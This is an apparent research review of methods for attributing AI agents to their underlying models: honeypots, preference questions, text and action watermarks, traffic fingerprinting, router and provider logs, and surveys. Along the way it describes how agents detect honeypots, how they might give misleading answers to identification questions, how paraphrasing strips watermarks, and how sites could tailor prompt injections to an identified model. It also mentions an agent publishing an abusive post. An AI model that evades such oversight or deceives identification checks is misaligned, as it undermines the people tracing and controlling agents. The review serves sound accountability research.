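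Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Yan and colleagues report that the entire preparation costs about $485 and that adding a model costs less than $17. The agent's operator pays up to 14 cents for answering 30 questions. No agent refused the questions in the main test, although agents that contact a service directly through its API may first ask their user for permission.

### Which agents the traps miss

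Honeypots sample only attacking agents that find the decoy. MJ Rathbun, for example, wrote an abusive blog post and had no reason to look for substation passwords. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that honeypots also miss AI systems that only prepare an attack, for example by writing malware offline. CAPTA can reach ordinary visitors to a site, but only those that complete the questions.

Such gaps can distort estimates of each model's share. Suppose 100 attacking agents run on model A and 100 on model B. If 80 of the A agents but only 20 of the B agents leave when the server prompts for a name, the honeypot will record 20 A agents and 80 B agents. Model B will look four times as common as model A, even if the honeypot identifies every remaining agent correctly. More honeypots of the same design wouldn't fix this.

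Traps also become less effective as attackers learn about them. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found in *Rouxii* that attack agents correctly identified 19% of honeypots without guidance and 97% with instructions on what to look for. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect this knowledge to spread faster among agents than among human hackers, because a detection method added to a popular harness becomes available to all its users at once.

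Pasquini and colleagues accept the point, calling deception a "depreciating asset", and try to make replacement traps easy to produce. Their system has Claude Opus 5 design a trap, sends agents to attack it, and then asks those agents whether they suspected anything. Another agent uses their answers to revise the trap. This may help defenders keep up, but each new trap needs new sample attacks before its templates work. A redesigned trap's accuracy should also be measured again, not assumed from the old figure.

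CAPTCHA-style questions will face the same problem if they become common, since users may refuse them or have their agents give misleading answers. Yan and colleagues propose mixing them with genuine puzzles that the agent must solve. That would discourage refusal, but an agent could solve the puzzles and still give misleading answers to the preference questions.

### Who else can use the answer

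In designing CAPTA, Yan and colleagues treat the website as an adversary that identifies a visitor's model in order to attack it more effectively. Different models have different weaknesses, so a malicious site could choose the prompt injection most likely to work on the model it has identified. A shop could also show an agent fake discounts while showing human customers the real prices.

Ordinary people therefore have a good reason to keep their agent's model private, and a site that identifies it for research or security should protect the result like other sensitive information about a visitor. Keeping the methods secret would probably help little, because a few hundred dollars would not stop a serious attacker. Site owners can still limit the harm by asking only when they need to know and by not publishing a model's name next to an account that others could then target.

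## Watermarks in agents' text and actions

A watermark is a pattern that someone deliberately adds to the words an agent writes or the actions it chooses, so that a detector can find it later. Models also differ by accident in their style, clicks and preferences.

### Counting favoured tokens

The simplest kind of text watermark comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It works like this:

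1. Before the model picks a token, the provider's software combines a secret key with the preceding token to get a random-looking number.
2. This number splits the vocabulary into a favoured group and the rest. The split changes with the preceding token, so no word is always in the favoured group.
3. The software raises the favoured tokens' scores by a fixed amount, then picks a token at random as usual. If several words would fit, a favoured one now has a better chance. If only one fits, it will probably win anyway.
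4. A detector with the same key later recreates the splits and counts how many of the text's tokens were in the favoured group.

The detector then calculates a z-score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, g is how many of them are favoured, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary in the favoured group. The numerator is the number of favoured tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical random variation in that number.

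With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If it contains 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, and chance would produce a count at least that high about once in 70,000 texts. If 13 of 20 tokens are favoured, the proportion is the same, but z is only about 1.3, and chance would produce a count at least that high 13% of the time.

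When 65% of a text's tokens are favoured, the text needs about 60 tokens to reach a z of 2.33, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 180 to reach a z of 4. If the watermark is weaker and only 55% are favoured, the text needs about 540 tokens to reach 2.33 and 1,600 to reach 4.

Much of what agents write is far shorter than this. The typical Codex commit message is 35 characters long, or perhaps ten tokens, and the required format of a tool call determines many of its tokens. Combining an agent's messages helps only if they differ, because the same words after the same context always get the same split. A template posted 100 times therefore provides little more evidence than one copy.

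### SynthID-Text and the watermarks in use

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text changes how the software picks each token without changing the model's scores. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the method as a tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, gives each a value based on the key and the preceding tokens, and advances those with higher values. The detector recalculates these values and checks whether their average is unusually high.

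Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and the key favours one or the other depending on the preceding words. Across many sentences, both words appear about as often as they would without a watermark. But after "2 + 2 =", every candidate is likely to be "4", so the tournament makes no difference.

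Google tested the method on about 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant drop in user feedback, according to *Watermarking* (2026). OpenAI uses a different method, textGrain, which Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, describes along with its limits. The main text watermarks in use are:

| Provider | Method | Text covered | Who can use the detector |
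|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through the API, Claude Code and most cloud services | Eligible regulators, police, media, researchers and some others |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Some API models if the customer turns it on; ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users, in a rollout announced in October 2026 | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

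A website owner or code maintainer generally can't check a suspicious comment without help from one of these organisations. Depending on the operator's choices, the comment may also have no watermark to find. API customers have to turn textGrain on, which someone running an abusive agent is unlikely to do. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, but warns that six older ones, including Opus 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark if the customer changes certain sampling settings. An operator using an open-weight model controls the software that picks the tokens and can leave the watermark out.

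Older incidents are usually out of reach. MJ Rathbun published its attack in February 2026, months before Anthropic or OpenAI introduced their text watermarks.

### How accurate the detectors are

OpenAI's detector found the textGrain watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models and detected the watermark in only 39% of prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. The two tests used different models, texts and detectors, so they don't show that textGrain is better than SynthID-Text.

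In theory, textGrain should be harder to detect than some earlier methods. In one of these, Gumbel-max, the key determines each random choice. textGrain leaves some randomness outside the key's control, partly so that answers to the same prompt vary more. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out how much of a watermark must survive editing for any detector to find it. For a text of 10,000 tokens in which the model's first choice always has a probability of 97.5%, their formulas imply that about 40% of the tokens must survive with textGrain, compared with about 6% with Gumbel-max. These figures are rough because the formulas ignore constant factors.

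Code is the most difficult case, and agents produce more of it than anything else. Nemecek and colleagues' detector had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57 on code from the two models, barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of those from one model reached 200 tokens. Anthropic points out that comments leave more room for a watermark than the code around them.

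False positives can also be more common than advertised. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 1% false-positive rate is often an average over all possible keys. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag 10% of it, the average is 1%. But a provider uses one key for everything, so if it happened to choose one of the worse keys, its rate would be 10%. The team tested 1,000 keys with its own reconstruction of textGrain's detector. The average stayed near 1%, but some keys had much higher rates.

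Another weakness of SynthID-Text's trained detector is that its threshold comes from a sample of unmarked text, so the 1% false-positive rate holds only for similar text. On Python code, the rate exceeded 1% for every key Dao and colleagues tried. A match on an agent's code is therefore weak evidence unless the provider has measured the false-positive rate on code.

For methods whose average rate is reliable, Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold. Suppose the detector flags only results that chance would produce 0.0025% of the time, averaged over keys. Then at most one key in 200 can have a false-positive rate above 0.5%, because otherwise the average would be higher than 0.0025%. The example with 130 favoured tokens out of 200 would still be flagged, but the minimum text length at 65% favoured tokens rises from about 60 tokens to about 180.

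### AI, provider or account?

An investigator may want to know whether AI wrote a text, which provider's model wrote it, or which customer's account it came from.

Finding any provider's watermark is evidence that AI was involved, but ruling AI out is much harder. Around 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, but Nemecek and colleagues note that each provider uses its own method and keys, with no shared way to check them all. Even if every detector found nothing, the text could have come from a model that doesn't watermark its output.

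To identify the provider, the investigator needs to know whose key matched the watermark. Anthropic's detector can estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved, but Anthropic describes only one key and no code that identifies the model version. A match therefore wouldn't distinguish Fable 5.2 from Haiku 4.5, though it would show the investigator which company to ask for logs.

Identifying an account requires a watermark that differs between customers and a record of which customer has which version. The provider can put a short message in the watermark, such as an account number or the name of a model version. Distinguishing 10,000 accounts takes 14 bits. Alternatively, it can give every customer a separate key, but then the detector has to try them all. With 10,000 keys and a 1% false-positive rate for each, an unmarked text would match about 100 customers' keys by chance. Keeping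 the overall rate at 1% would require a rate of one in a million per key, which takes about 250 tokens of text if 65% of them are favoured.

Anthropic says that its watermark can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't confirm this, because a watermarking system with a separate key for each customer would look the same to them.

### Watermarks on actions

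Clicks and commands contain few words, so some researchers put the watermark in the agent's decisions. In *Agent Guide* (2025), the model assigns probabilities to a list of possible behaviours in each round. The software uses a key to raise the probabilities of some favoured behaviours, then picks one from the whole list for the agent to carry out. A detector counts the favoured choices over many rounds and calculates a z-score.

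The arithmetic is the same as for text, with choices in place of tokens. If the watermark favours half the behaviours and the agent picks a favoured one 65% of the time, detecting the watermark at a 1% false-positive rate takes about 60 choices. An agent that completes its task in ten steps won't provide enough evidence.

Changing the probabilities can also make the agent worse at its job. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the effects can build up over long tasks. For instance, if each changed choice had a 1% chance of causing a mistake, 60 changed choices would have a 45% chance of causing at least one mistake.

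*AgentMark* (2026) avoids this by leaving the agent's probabilities unchanged and using the key only to make the random draw. It can also embed an identifier, in fewer steps when the probabilities are spread more evenly. If an agent gives four behaviours probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, one choice can carry at most 1.85 bits, so embedding a 14-bit account number takes at least eight choices. If it gives one behaviour 95% and another 5%, the limit falls to 0.29 bits and at least 49 choices are needed. Making the identifier recoverable when some steps are missing takes more choices still.

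AgentMark may affect an agent's performance even if it preserves the probabilities that the model reports for its possible actions. To get those probabilities, AgentMark has the agent list its options before each step, and an agent that does this may behave differently from one that just acts.

*LoRo-Mark* (2026) notes that AgentMark also works with models available only through an API. The operator can therefore add the watermark without the model provider's help. If the operator switches from Claude to Kimi but keeps the same key, the agent's choices will carry the same watermark. The watermark identifies the agent or its operator, but it identifies the model only if a reliable record shows which model the agent was using at the time.

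Other methods use longer patterns. SeqWM, the system in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, makes each marked choice depend on earlier ones. AgentWM, which *LoRo-Mark* also describes, chooses among series of tool calls that achieve the same result and favours different series for different users.

A site's operator sees only the steps an agent takes on that site, and usually not the options the agent rejected. The agent's situation also changes as it works, and *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) calls reliable detection under those conditions an open question.

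### Marks that prove ownership

A developer that wants to be able to prove a competitor is using a copy of its model can train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions, then ask the suspected copy those questions. In a method called Chain & Hash, a cryptographic function picks each answer from a fixed list. This prevents the developer from finding quirks in a competitor's model and claiming to have put them there. With 256 possible answers, an unrelated model would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of giving the chosen answers to three questions.

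The mark appears only in the model's answers to the questions, so someone has to ask them. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the paper that introduced SynthID-Text, likewise describes marks that depend on trigger phrases as mainly for finding unauthorised use of a model, not for attributing a particular text. An investigator therefore can't test an agent's old posts this way, but one with access to the agent's model could test whether that model is a copy.

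ActHook applies watermarking to actions. A secret trigger makes the agent perform an extra action, and the investigator can compare this with the agent's response to a fake trigger. If the developer shared the trigger, a website could put it on a page, as CAPTA does with preference questions. But the harness might stop the agent from responding, and each use could reveal the trigger to people who want to remove it.

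### Lost, forged and misleading watermarks

Editing weakens text watermarks. Detection of textGrain fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. At that rate, the detector would find no watermark in 83% of edited OpenAI texts and 99% of unmarked texts, so finding none would be only weak evidence against OpenAI as the source.

A full rewrite does more damage to a watermark. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that one paraphrasing method removed nearly 100% of watermarks that work by favouring certain tokens. A tool for removing Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 GitHub stars within a week of Anthropic's announcement, but nobody had published evidence that it worked.

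People can also forge a watermark to implicate a provider. According to the survey, watermarks that survive more editing are easier to forge.

Watermarks can also implicate the wrong provider by accident. If an agent running on Kimi quotes a long passage that Claude wrote, its post may contain Claude's watermark. The same can happen if the agent uses Claude to translate its text, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. Distillation is another possible cause, since *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on another text watermark, found that a model trained on watermarked output can inherit a detectable trace.

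### Legal duties in the EU and China

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to older ones from 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

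The marking requirement covers an agent's blog posts, emails and pull request descriptions, and Nemecek and colleagues also count code. But ACS's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* quotes an exception for "very short text", which may exempt many search terms, commit messages and commands. Clicks and purchases aren't among the listed types of output. The mark only has to show that the content is artificial, so a provider can comply without revealing which model produced it.

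A separate rule requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, according to a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The rule could apply to an agent that emails a stranger, but an agent can disclose that it is an AI without naming its model.

China's labelling measures for AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require more identifying information. A file's metadata must include a hidden label with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures also require visible labels in many cases and encourage watermarks. The hidden label could identify the provider of a document that an agent uploads, but it is lost when the agent pastes the text into a comment box. Like the EU's marking duty, the measures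 cover generated content but not the agent's actions.

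## API traffic on the network and in usage records

Before each click, command or purchase, an agent's harness has to send the transcript to a model and wait for a reply. Unless the model runs on the same machine, this exchange crosses a network, and the companies that handle it usually keep records of it for billing.

The parties that can observe this traffic are on the route from the harness to the model. They include the operator's employer, internet provider or cloud host, followed by the router and the model's provider.

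### What the destination reveals

To reach an API, the harness looks up the API's address and opens an encrypted connection. The lookup and the first message of the connection usually contain the service's name unencrypted. If a machine contacts Anthropic's API every few seconds at three in the morning, a network observer has good evidence that some program is using Claude. But the model's name is inside the encrypted request, so the observer can't tell which Claude model it is.

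Other destinations reveal less. Amazon sells models from several companies through its Bedrock service, so a connection to Bedrock doesn't identify the model's developer. OpenRouter advertises a single interface to more than 500 models and 80 providers, and can switch providers when one goes down. Many companies also run a gateway, a program that forwards all their staff's AI requests and lets the company log and limit them. Someone watching from outside sees only the gateway's connections, with everyone's requests mixed together.

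An employer can install its own security certificate on machines it manages, decrypt their traffic and read the model's name in the request. An internet provider can't do this, so it can use only what encryption leaves visible.

### Packet sizes and gaps between tokens

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its approximate length or the time it crosses the network. Most APIs can stream a reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If a packet carries one token, its size shows roughly how many characters the token has, and the time since the previous packet shows how long the token took to arrive.

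*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) tested how much packet timing reveals about a user's prompt. The team ran a user's program on a virtual machine, used the host computer to capture its encrypted traffic to and from OpenAI and Anthropic, and kept only the delays between packets. For each model, they recorded 250 replies to each of two prompts, then tried to tell the prompts apart in another 500 replies. They could reliably tell whether the user had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random numbers.

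One likely reason is a common method of speeding up models, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The small model can easily draft "1, 2, 3, 4", so those tokens arrive in bursts, while random numbers arrive more slowly because most of the drafts are wrong.

Timing could help identify a model as well as tell two prompts apart. Larger models tend to take longer over each token, and models differ in how they split text into tokens. Suppose model A takes 20 milliseconds per token on average and model B takes 25, with individual gaps between tokens varying by about 10 milliseconds. Over 200 tokens, the average gap is accurate to about 0.7 milliseconds, easily enough to separate the two models.

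But the speed also depends on how busy the provider is. If heavy demand slows model A by a quarter, its average gap between tokens becomes 25 milliseconds and it looks like model B. Recording more tokens during the same busy hour wouldn't help, because they would all be slow.

Several other things can change the timing or hide it:

- Batching. Providers usually process many customers' requests together, so the gaps in one reply depend partly on the size of everyone else's requests.
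- Speed settings. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast as the regular service, so one model can have two very different speeds.
- Grouping. The timing study found that some packets contained more than one token. If a provider deliberately sends tokens in groups at regular intervals, most of the gaps disappear.
- Padding. A provider can add extra bytes to each packet to hide the length of the token. This doesn't change the gaps.

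An observer would therefore need reference recordings from the same provider, made with the same settings and under similar load. For an open-weight model, the observer would need separate recordings for every provider that might be serving it.

### AgentPrint

Agents also produce traffic patterns that last much longer than a single token. For example, an agent that generates an image may send a short description, send nothing while a tool runs, and then send a large burst of data. A text conversation produces a more even stream.

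Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used such patterns to build a classifier called AgentPrint. It watches the encrypted connection between a user and a hosted agent with a particular job, such as finding scientific papers or drawing diagrams. The method has four steps:

1. Ask each agent to suggest requests that suit its abilities, then refine them so that they reliably trigger its main functions.
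2. Send the requests and record the traffic.
3. Divide each recording into equal slices of time, and count the packets and bytes in each slice. Repeat this with slices of different lengths.
4. Train a neural network to recognise the agent from these counts.

AgentPrint distinguished five kinds of behaviour, such as web search and image generation, with 94.1% accuracy. It distinguished 50 agents with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 2% for random guessing, and a macro F1 of 0.866. In open-set tests, the median F1 stayed above 0.80.

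These scores measure how well AgentPrint identifies the agent. Much of the pattern comes from the agent's tools and the order in which it uses them, which can stay the same when its operator changes the model. The experiment doesn't show whether AgentPrint would detect a change of model.

Accuracy would probably also be lower with ordinary users, because the team chose requests that bring out each agent's distinctive traffic. They note that an email-writing agent answering a casual health question produces little of it. A busy provider could lengthen the pauses, and padding could hide the amount of data, though the order of pauses and bursts might stay the same.

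### What a router records

A router's customers name a model in each request and pay for the tokens, so the router doesn't need to infer the model from traffic patterns. Its logs also cover many developers' models in one place. The name can still be wrong, as the tests of shadow APIs showed.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, is the most detailed public account of such logs. It analyses records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. Each record gives the time, model, provider, token count and response speed, along with details such as whether the model called a tool. The team estimated customers' locations from their billing addresses and had no access to the text of prompts or responses.

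The topic data came from a separate program that labelled about 0.25% of prompts. It covered only customers who had agreed to it in return for lower prices, and it read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. In an agent's request, those characters may well be the harness's standing instructions, so the label might describe the harness better than the task.

The records don't mark which requests came from agents. Aubakirova and colleagues instead infer a rise in "agentic inference" from several trends, each of which could have another cause:

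| Sign | Earlier | Late 2025 | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens handled by reasoning models | Almost none in early 2025 | Over 50% | People asking a chatbot hard questions |
| Average prompt | About 1,500 tokens | Over 6,000 tokens | People pasting in long documents |
| Average reply | About 150 tokens | About 400 tokens | Reasoning that counts as part of the reply |
| Tokens used for programming | About 11% in early 2025 | Over 50% | People asking for pieces of code |
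| Tokens in requests that ended in a tool call | Lower | Higher | Chatbots making a single web search |

Together, the trends are good evidence that agents' use of the platform grew. But the study also describes the median request as part of an agent-like loop, which averages can't establish. If one request in ten had 42,000 tokens and the other nine had 2,000 each, the average would be 6,000 and the median only 2,000. A distribution like this is plausible, since programming requests often exceeded 20,000 tokens while other kinds stayed much shorter.

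Tool calls are the most direct sign of an agent, but the request that produces an agent's final answer doesn't end in one, even though it may contain the longest transcript of the session.

Over the year, closed models from outside China handled 70% of tokens on average. Open-weight models from outside China handled 13.7%, and Chinese open-weight models handled 13.0%. The Chinese open-weight share ranged from 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

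The results for requests with tools are more relevant to agents. In early 2025, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 accounted for most of the tokens in these requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained share quickly from late September, and Grok Code Fast and GLM 4.5 also became noticeable.

The study puts Anthropic's share of programming above 60% for most of the period. This is a share of spending according to the text but a share of requests according to the chart's caption, and the two could differ a lot for an expensive model. The chart also leaves out xAI, which offered its model for free for a time.

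Some of Aubakirova and colleagues' caveats suggest that OpenRouter's traffic is not representative, although they describe it that way. They note that people often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't measure usage. Total use of small models could therefore have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell.

### OpenRouter in late 2026

The 2025 shares are now out of date. US-developed models accounted for about 30% of OpenRouter's traffic in August 2026, down from roughly 70% a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026).

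More recent news reports give combined totals only for the nine most-used models. The table uses figures for the week ending 22 November from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Models | Tokens (trillions) | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 65 | 31% |
| Five other Chinese models in the top nine | 46 | 22% |
| Three US models in the top nine | 19 | 9% |
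| All models outside the top nine | 80 | 38% |
| Total | 210 | 100% |

Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of the tokens. The US share could be anywhere from 9% to 47%, depending on who developed the models outside the top nine. The US share in August, 30%, is within that range, so these figures don't show whether it has fallen further.

US models can lose share even as people use them more. The whole platform handled 7.18 trillion tokens in a week in November 2025. A year later, just three US models handled 19.21 trillion.

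A model's rank can also depend heavily on whether usage is measured in requests or tokens. OpenRouter reports that in the week beginning 19 October 2026, DeepSeek received 26.5% of text requests, OpenAI 18.5% and Anthropic 5.5%. A model called Jev 1.13 received 603 million requests in the 10,000-token category of OpenRouter's request-length chart, more than any other named model in that category. Yet it wasn't in the weekly top ten by tokens, presumably because its requests were short.

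Writing and changing software accounted for 16.2% of spending on OpenRouter, more than any other type of task, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

Price explains much of the gap between tokens and spending. An OpenRouter employee quoted in 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* said Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than leading Anthropic and OpenAI models. At those prices, the same budget buys 2.5 to 10 times as many tokens.

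Token counts also give extra weight to long sessions, because the harness resends the whole transcript at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 10 steps processes 55,000 tokens (1,000 + 2,000 and so on up to 10,000), while one that takes 100 steps processes 5,050,000. The second agent takes ten times as many steps but adds about 92 times as many tokens to its model's total. Providers often charge less for repeated text, so the difference in spending would be smaller.

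None of these measures counts agents, and the rankings do not always identify a model's developer. The third most-used model over the 30 days to late October was Space Bunny Alpha, whose developer OpenRouter lists only as "stealth". Even an operator with complete records of using it could not have told from the model's name who developed it.

### Who uses a router, and who doesn't

Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures leave out usage through model developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, and consumer apps, as well as models that companies run on their own machines. For example, a bank that runs a thousand agents on Claude through Amazon's cloud platform would add nothing to Claude's total. The public rankings also exclude requests that customers choose to keep private.

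Companies with large, steady needs have good reason to buy directly from a provider, where they can negotiate prices and terms. Routers appeal more to developers who want to compare models or switch to a cheaper one without rewriting their software. Router traffic therefore probably overstates the use of cheap models and understates the use of models that companies buy under contract. Spending data from the payments company Ramp fit this, since Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated US businesses' AI purchases in August 2026, according to another Fortune article (2026).

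Free offers can have an especially large effect. Two of the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's October ranking were free versions. The free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash averaged 1.8 trillion tokens a day over the week, but on the latest day in the ranking it wasn't in the top ten, and the tenth model had 625 billion. An analyst who used that week to estimate which models agents normally run on would have counted a lot of temporary traffic.

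A few applications can also affect the totals. In March 2026, OpenRouter listed the largest apps and agents that had agreed to public tracking. OpenClaw had used 13.7 trillion tokens, Kilo Code 4.98 trillion, BLACKBOXAI 1.62 trillion and Claude Code 1.57 trillion. OpenClaw had used more than the other three together, so if its users switched models, OpenRouter's model ranking could change.

A company can switch models abruptly. Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026 to save money, according to 许's article. The same article reports that Claude and ChatGPT were still the most used models at LaunchLemonade, a platform for agents in regulated industries, where GLM 5.2 had only reached the top five. Both accounts could be accurate, because the two platforms' customers want different things.

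Looking only at US companies doesn't remove the problem, because the US firms most interested in cheap models may be the most likely to use OpenRouter. Chinese models' share of the tokens that US firms used through OpenRouter averaged 4.5% in the first half of 2025 and had peaked at 46% by early July 2026. Fortune put it at 58% by the middle of that month.

### What a provider can count

A provider knows which version of its own models it ran for each request, but it still has to work out which requests came from agents.

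In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, and treated each tool call as a piece of an agent's behaviour. This is practical because tool calls have a recognisable format in API requests. But it also counts a chatbot that makes one web search as an agent, and it can miss a harness that prompts the model to write commands as ordinary text and then runs them.

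The team had Claude rate, from 1 to 10, the risk and the autonomy of each of roughly one million sampled tool calls, using the surrounding context, including the system prompt and earlier conversation. Another program grouped similar actions, so the published results describe groups such as sending meeting reminders, not individual customers.

Anthropic estimates that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because when the team checked Claude's judgements, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes identified involvement where there was none.

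Anthropic could measure how long an agent worked before stopping only in Claude Code, where it can link an agent's requests. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people, but it included only interactive sessions, so it left out agents that run unattended.

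Even complete logs from Anthropic would cover only Claude. If an agent uses Claude to write code and Kimi to search the web, Anthropic has records of the coding requests, but the search requests are in the records of Moonshot or another provider hosting Kimi. When Lindy switched to DeepSeek, its requests to Claude would have stopped, and Anthropic couldn't have told from its traffic whether Lindy's agents had shut down or were running on another model.

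A provider also often can't tell what product it is supplying. Its customer may be a software company that sells an agent to thousands of businesses, whose requests all arrive through one account. Anthropic says an agent that looks autonomous in API traffic may have a person checking the results later. It also thinks many of the riskiest actions in its sample were tests, including many of the apparent attempts to steal data.

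The developer of an open-weight model may have no records of its use. If another company runs a DeepSeek model, for example, that company has the logs, and if someone runs the model on a laptop, there may be no usage record outside the laptop.

### Privacy

Traffic analysis can reveal more about people than which agents they use. Zhang, Deng and colleagues also tested whether they could infer a person's occupation from the agents that person used, since software engineers tend to use coding agents and medical researchers tend to use agents that search the literature. They divided occupations into 12 groups and gave the program three guesses at each person's group, so random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

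The three guesses included the right group for 69.1% of 49 real participants. For simulated users, the rate was 73.9% in occupations where language models are most useful and 58.9% across all 923 occupations. The team warns that repeated use of a diagnostic agent could reveal an illness in the same way, and the user would have no sign that anyone was watching.

Usage reports can avoid much of this harm because they publish totals. OpenRouter can report a model's token count without naming the customers who used it, and Anthropic leaves out groups of actions that involve too few calls or customers. But these practices also hide rare uses. If three customers were running a new kind of agent that broke into servers, it might never show up in the published results, though a regulator would probably want to know.

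Privacy rules also make the reports harder to check. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the API data, so where possible they tested Claude's classifications on internal data. Outsiders have to trust both the classifications and the company's totals.

Usage reports are still the better way to estimate how widely agents use each model. Traffic analysis would require monitoring many people's connections, and AgentPrint would identify the agent but not the model. An organisation has a stronger case for monitoring its own network for undeclared agents. It can start by listing the AI services its machines contact, which is much less intrusive than working out what each employee's agent is doing.

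## Surveys and public inventories of agents

Usage records miss many private agents, including those that companies run on their own machines or through a cloud contract. Researchers can survey the people who built these agents, who usually know more about them than outsiders do. They can also study what builders leave in public, such as product documentation, downloadable tools and servers open to the internet.

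### Asking the people who build agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 interviews with an online survey that ran from 28 July to 29 October 2025. The team advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit on agents, at a meetup for people running agents in production, in a Berkeley online course, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. They received 306 valid responses and kept the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot.

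For the interviews, the researchers started with teams they knew at large technology companies, then added others to get a wider range of industries, company sizes and countries. Fourteen of the 20 systems were in production and six were pilots.

The information about specific models comes from the interviews. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, and ten said they used Claude (Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1) or OpenAI's o3. The other three teams used open-weight models for reasons such as a volume of work that would have cost too much through an API, or rules against sharing sensitive data.

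Only 22 survey respondents reported how many models their system used. Of those systems, 9 (41%) used one model and 13 (59%) used several. Even if the 22 were a random sample, the true share using several models could easily be anywhere from 39% to 77%.

The interviews also support this, since half of the teams combined models. Some sent simple subtasks to a cheaper model, and others paired a language model with one for speech or chemistry. Some also kept an old model running alongside its replacement because the new one broke parts of the agent.

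These agents also differ from the ones most likely to worry a website owner or code maintainer, such as MJ Rathbun. About half served the company's own employees, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

### What a survey can get wrong

Nobody has a list of all agents, so surveys can't sample them at random the way an election pollster samples registered voters. Pan and colleagues reached people who attend agent events or follow the right accounts, and they acknowledge that their respondents probably skew towards their own professional networks. A larger survey that recruited people the same way would have the same skew. Nobody can calculate a response rate either, because the number of people who saw the invitation is unknown.

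Secrecy makes this worse, because some companies' policies stopped their teams from giving interviews, and people who use agents to break into servers are unlikely to report it on a form. The interviewed teams are anonymous, which probably made them more willing to talk but prevents anyone from checking their answers against other records.

Respondents may also not know the answer. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 102 people who worked for, or consulted to, organisations with at least 100 employees. Among those who answered the question, 27% couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Most of those running open-weight models couldn't say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory. Someone who buys an agent as a finished product may know only the product's name, and silent fallbacks and helper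 models can mislead even the engineer who set it up.

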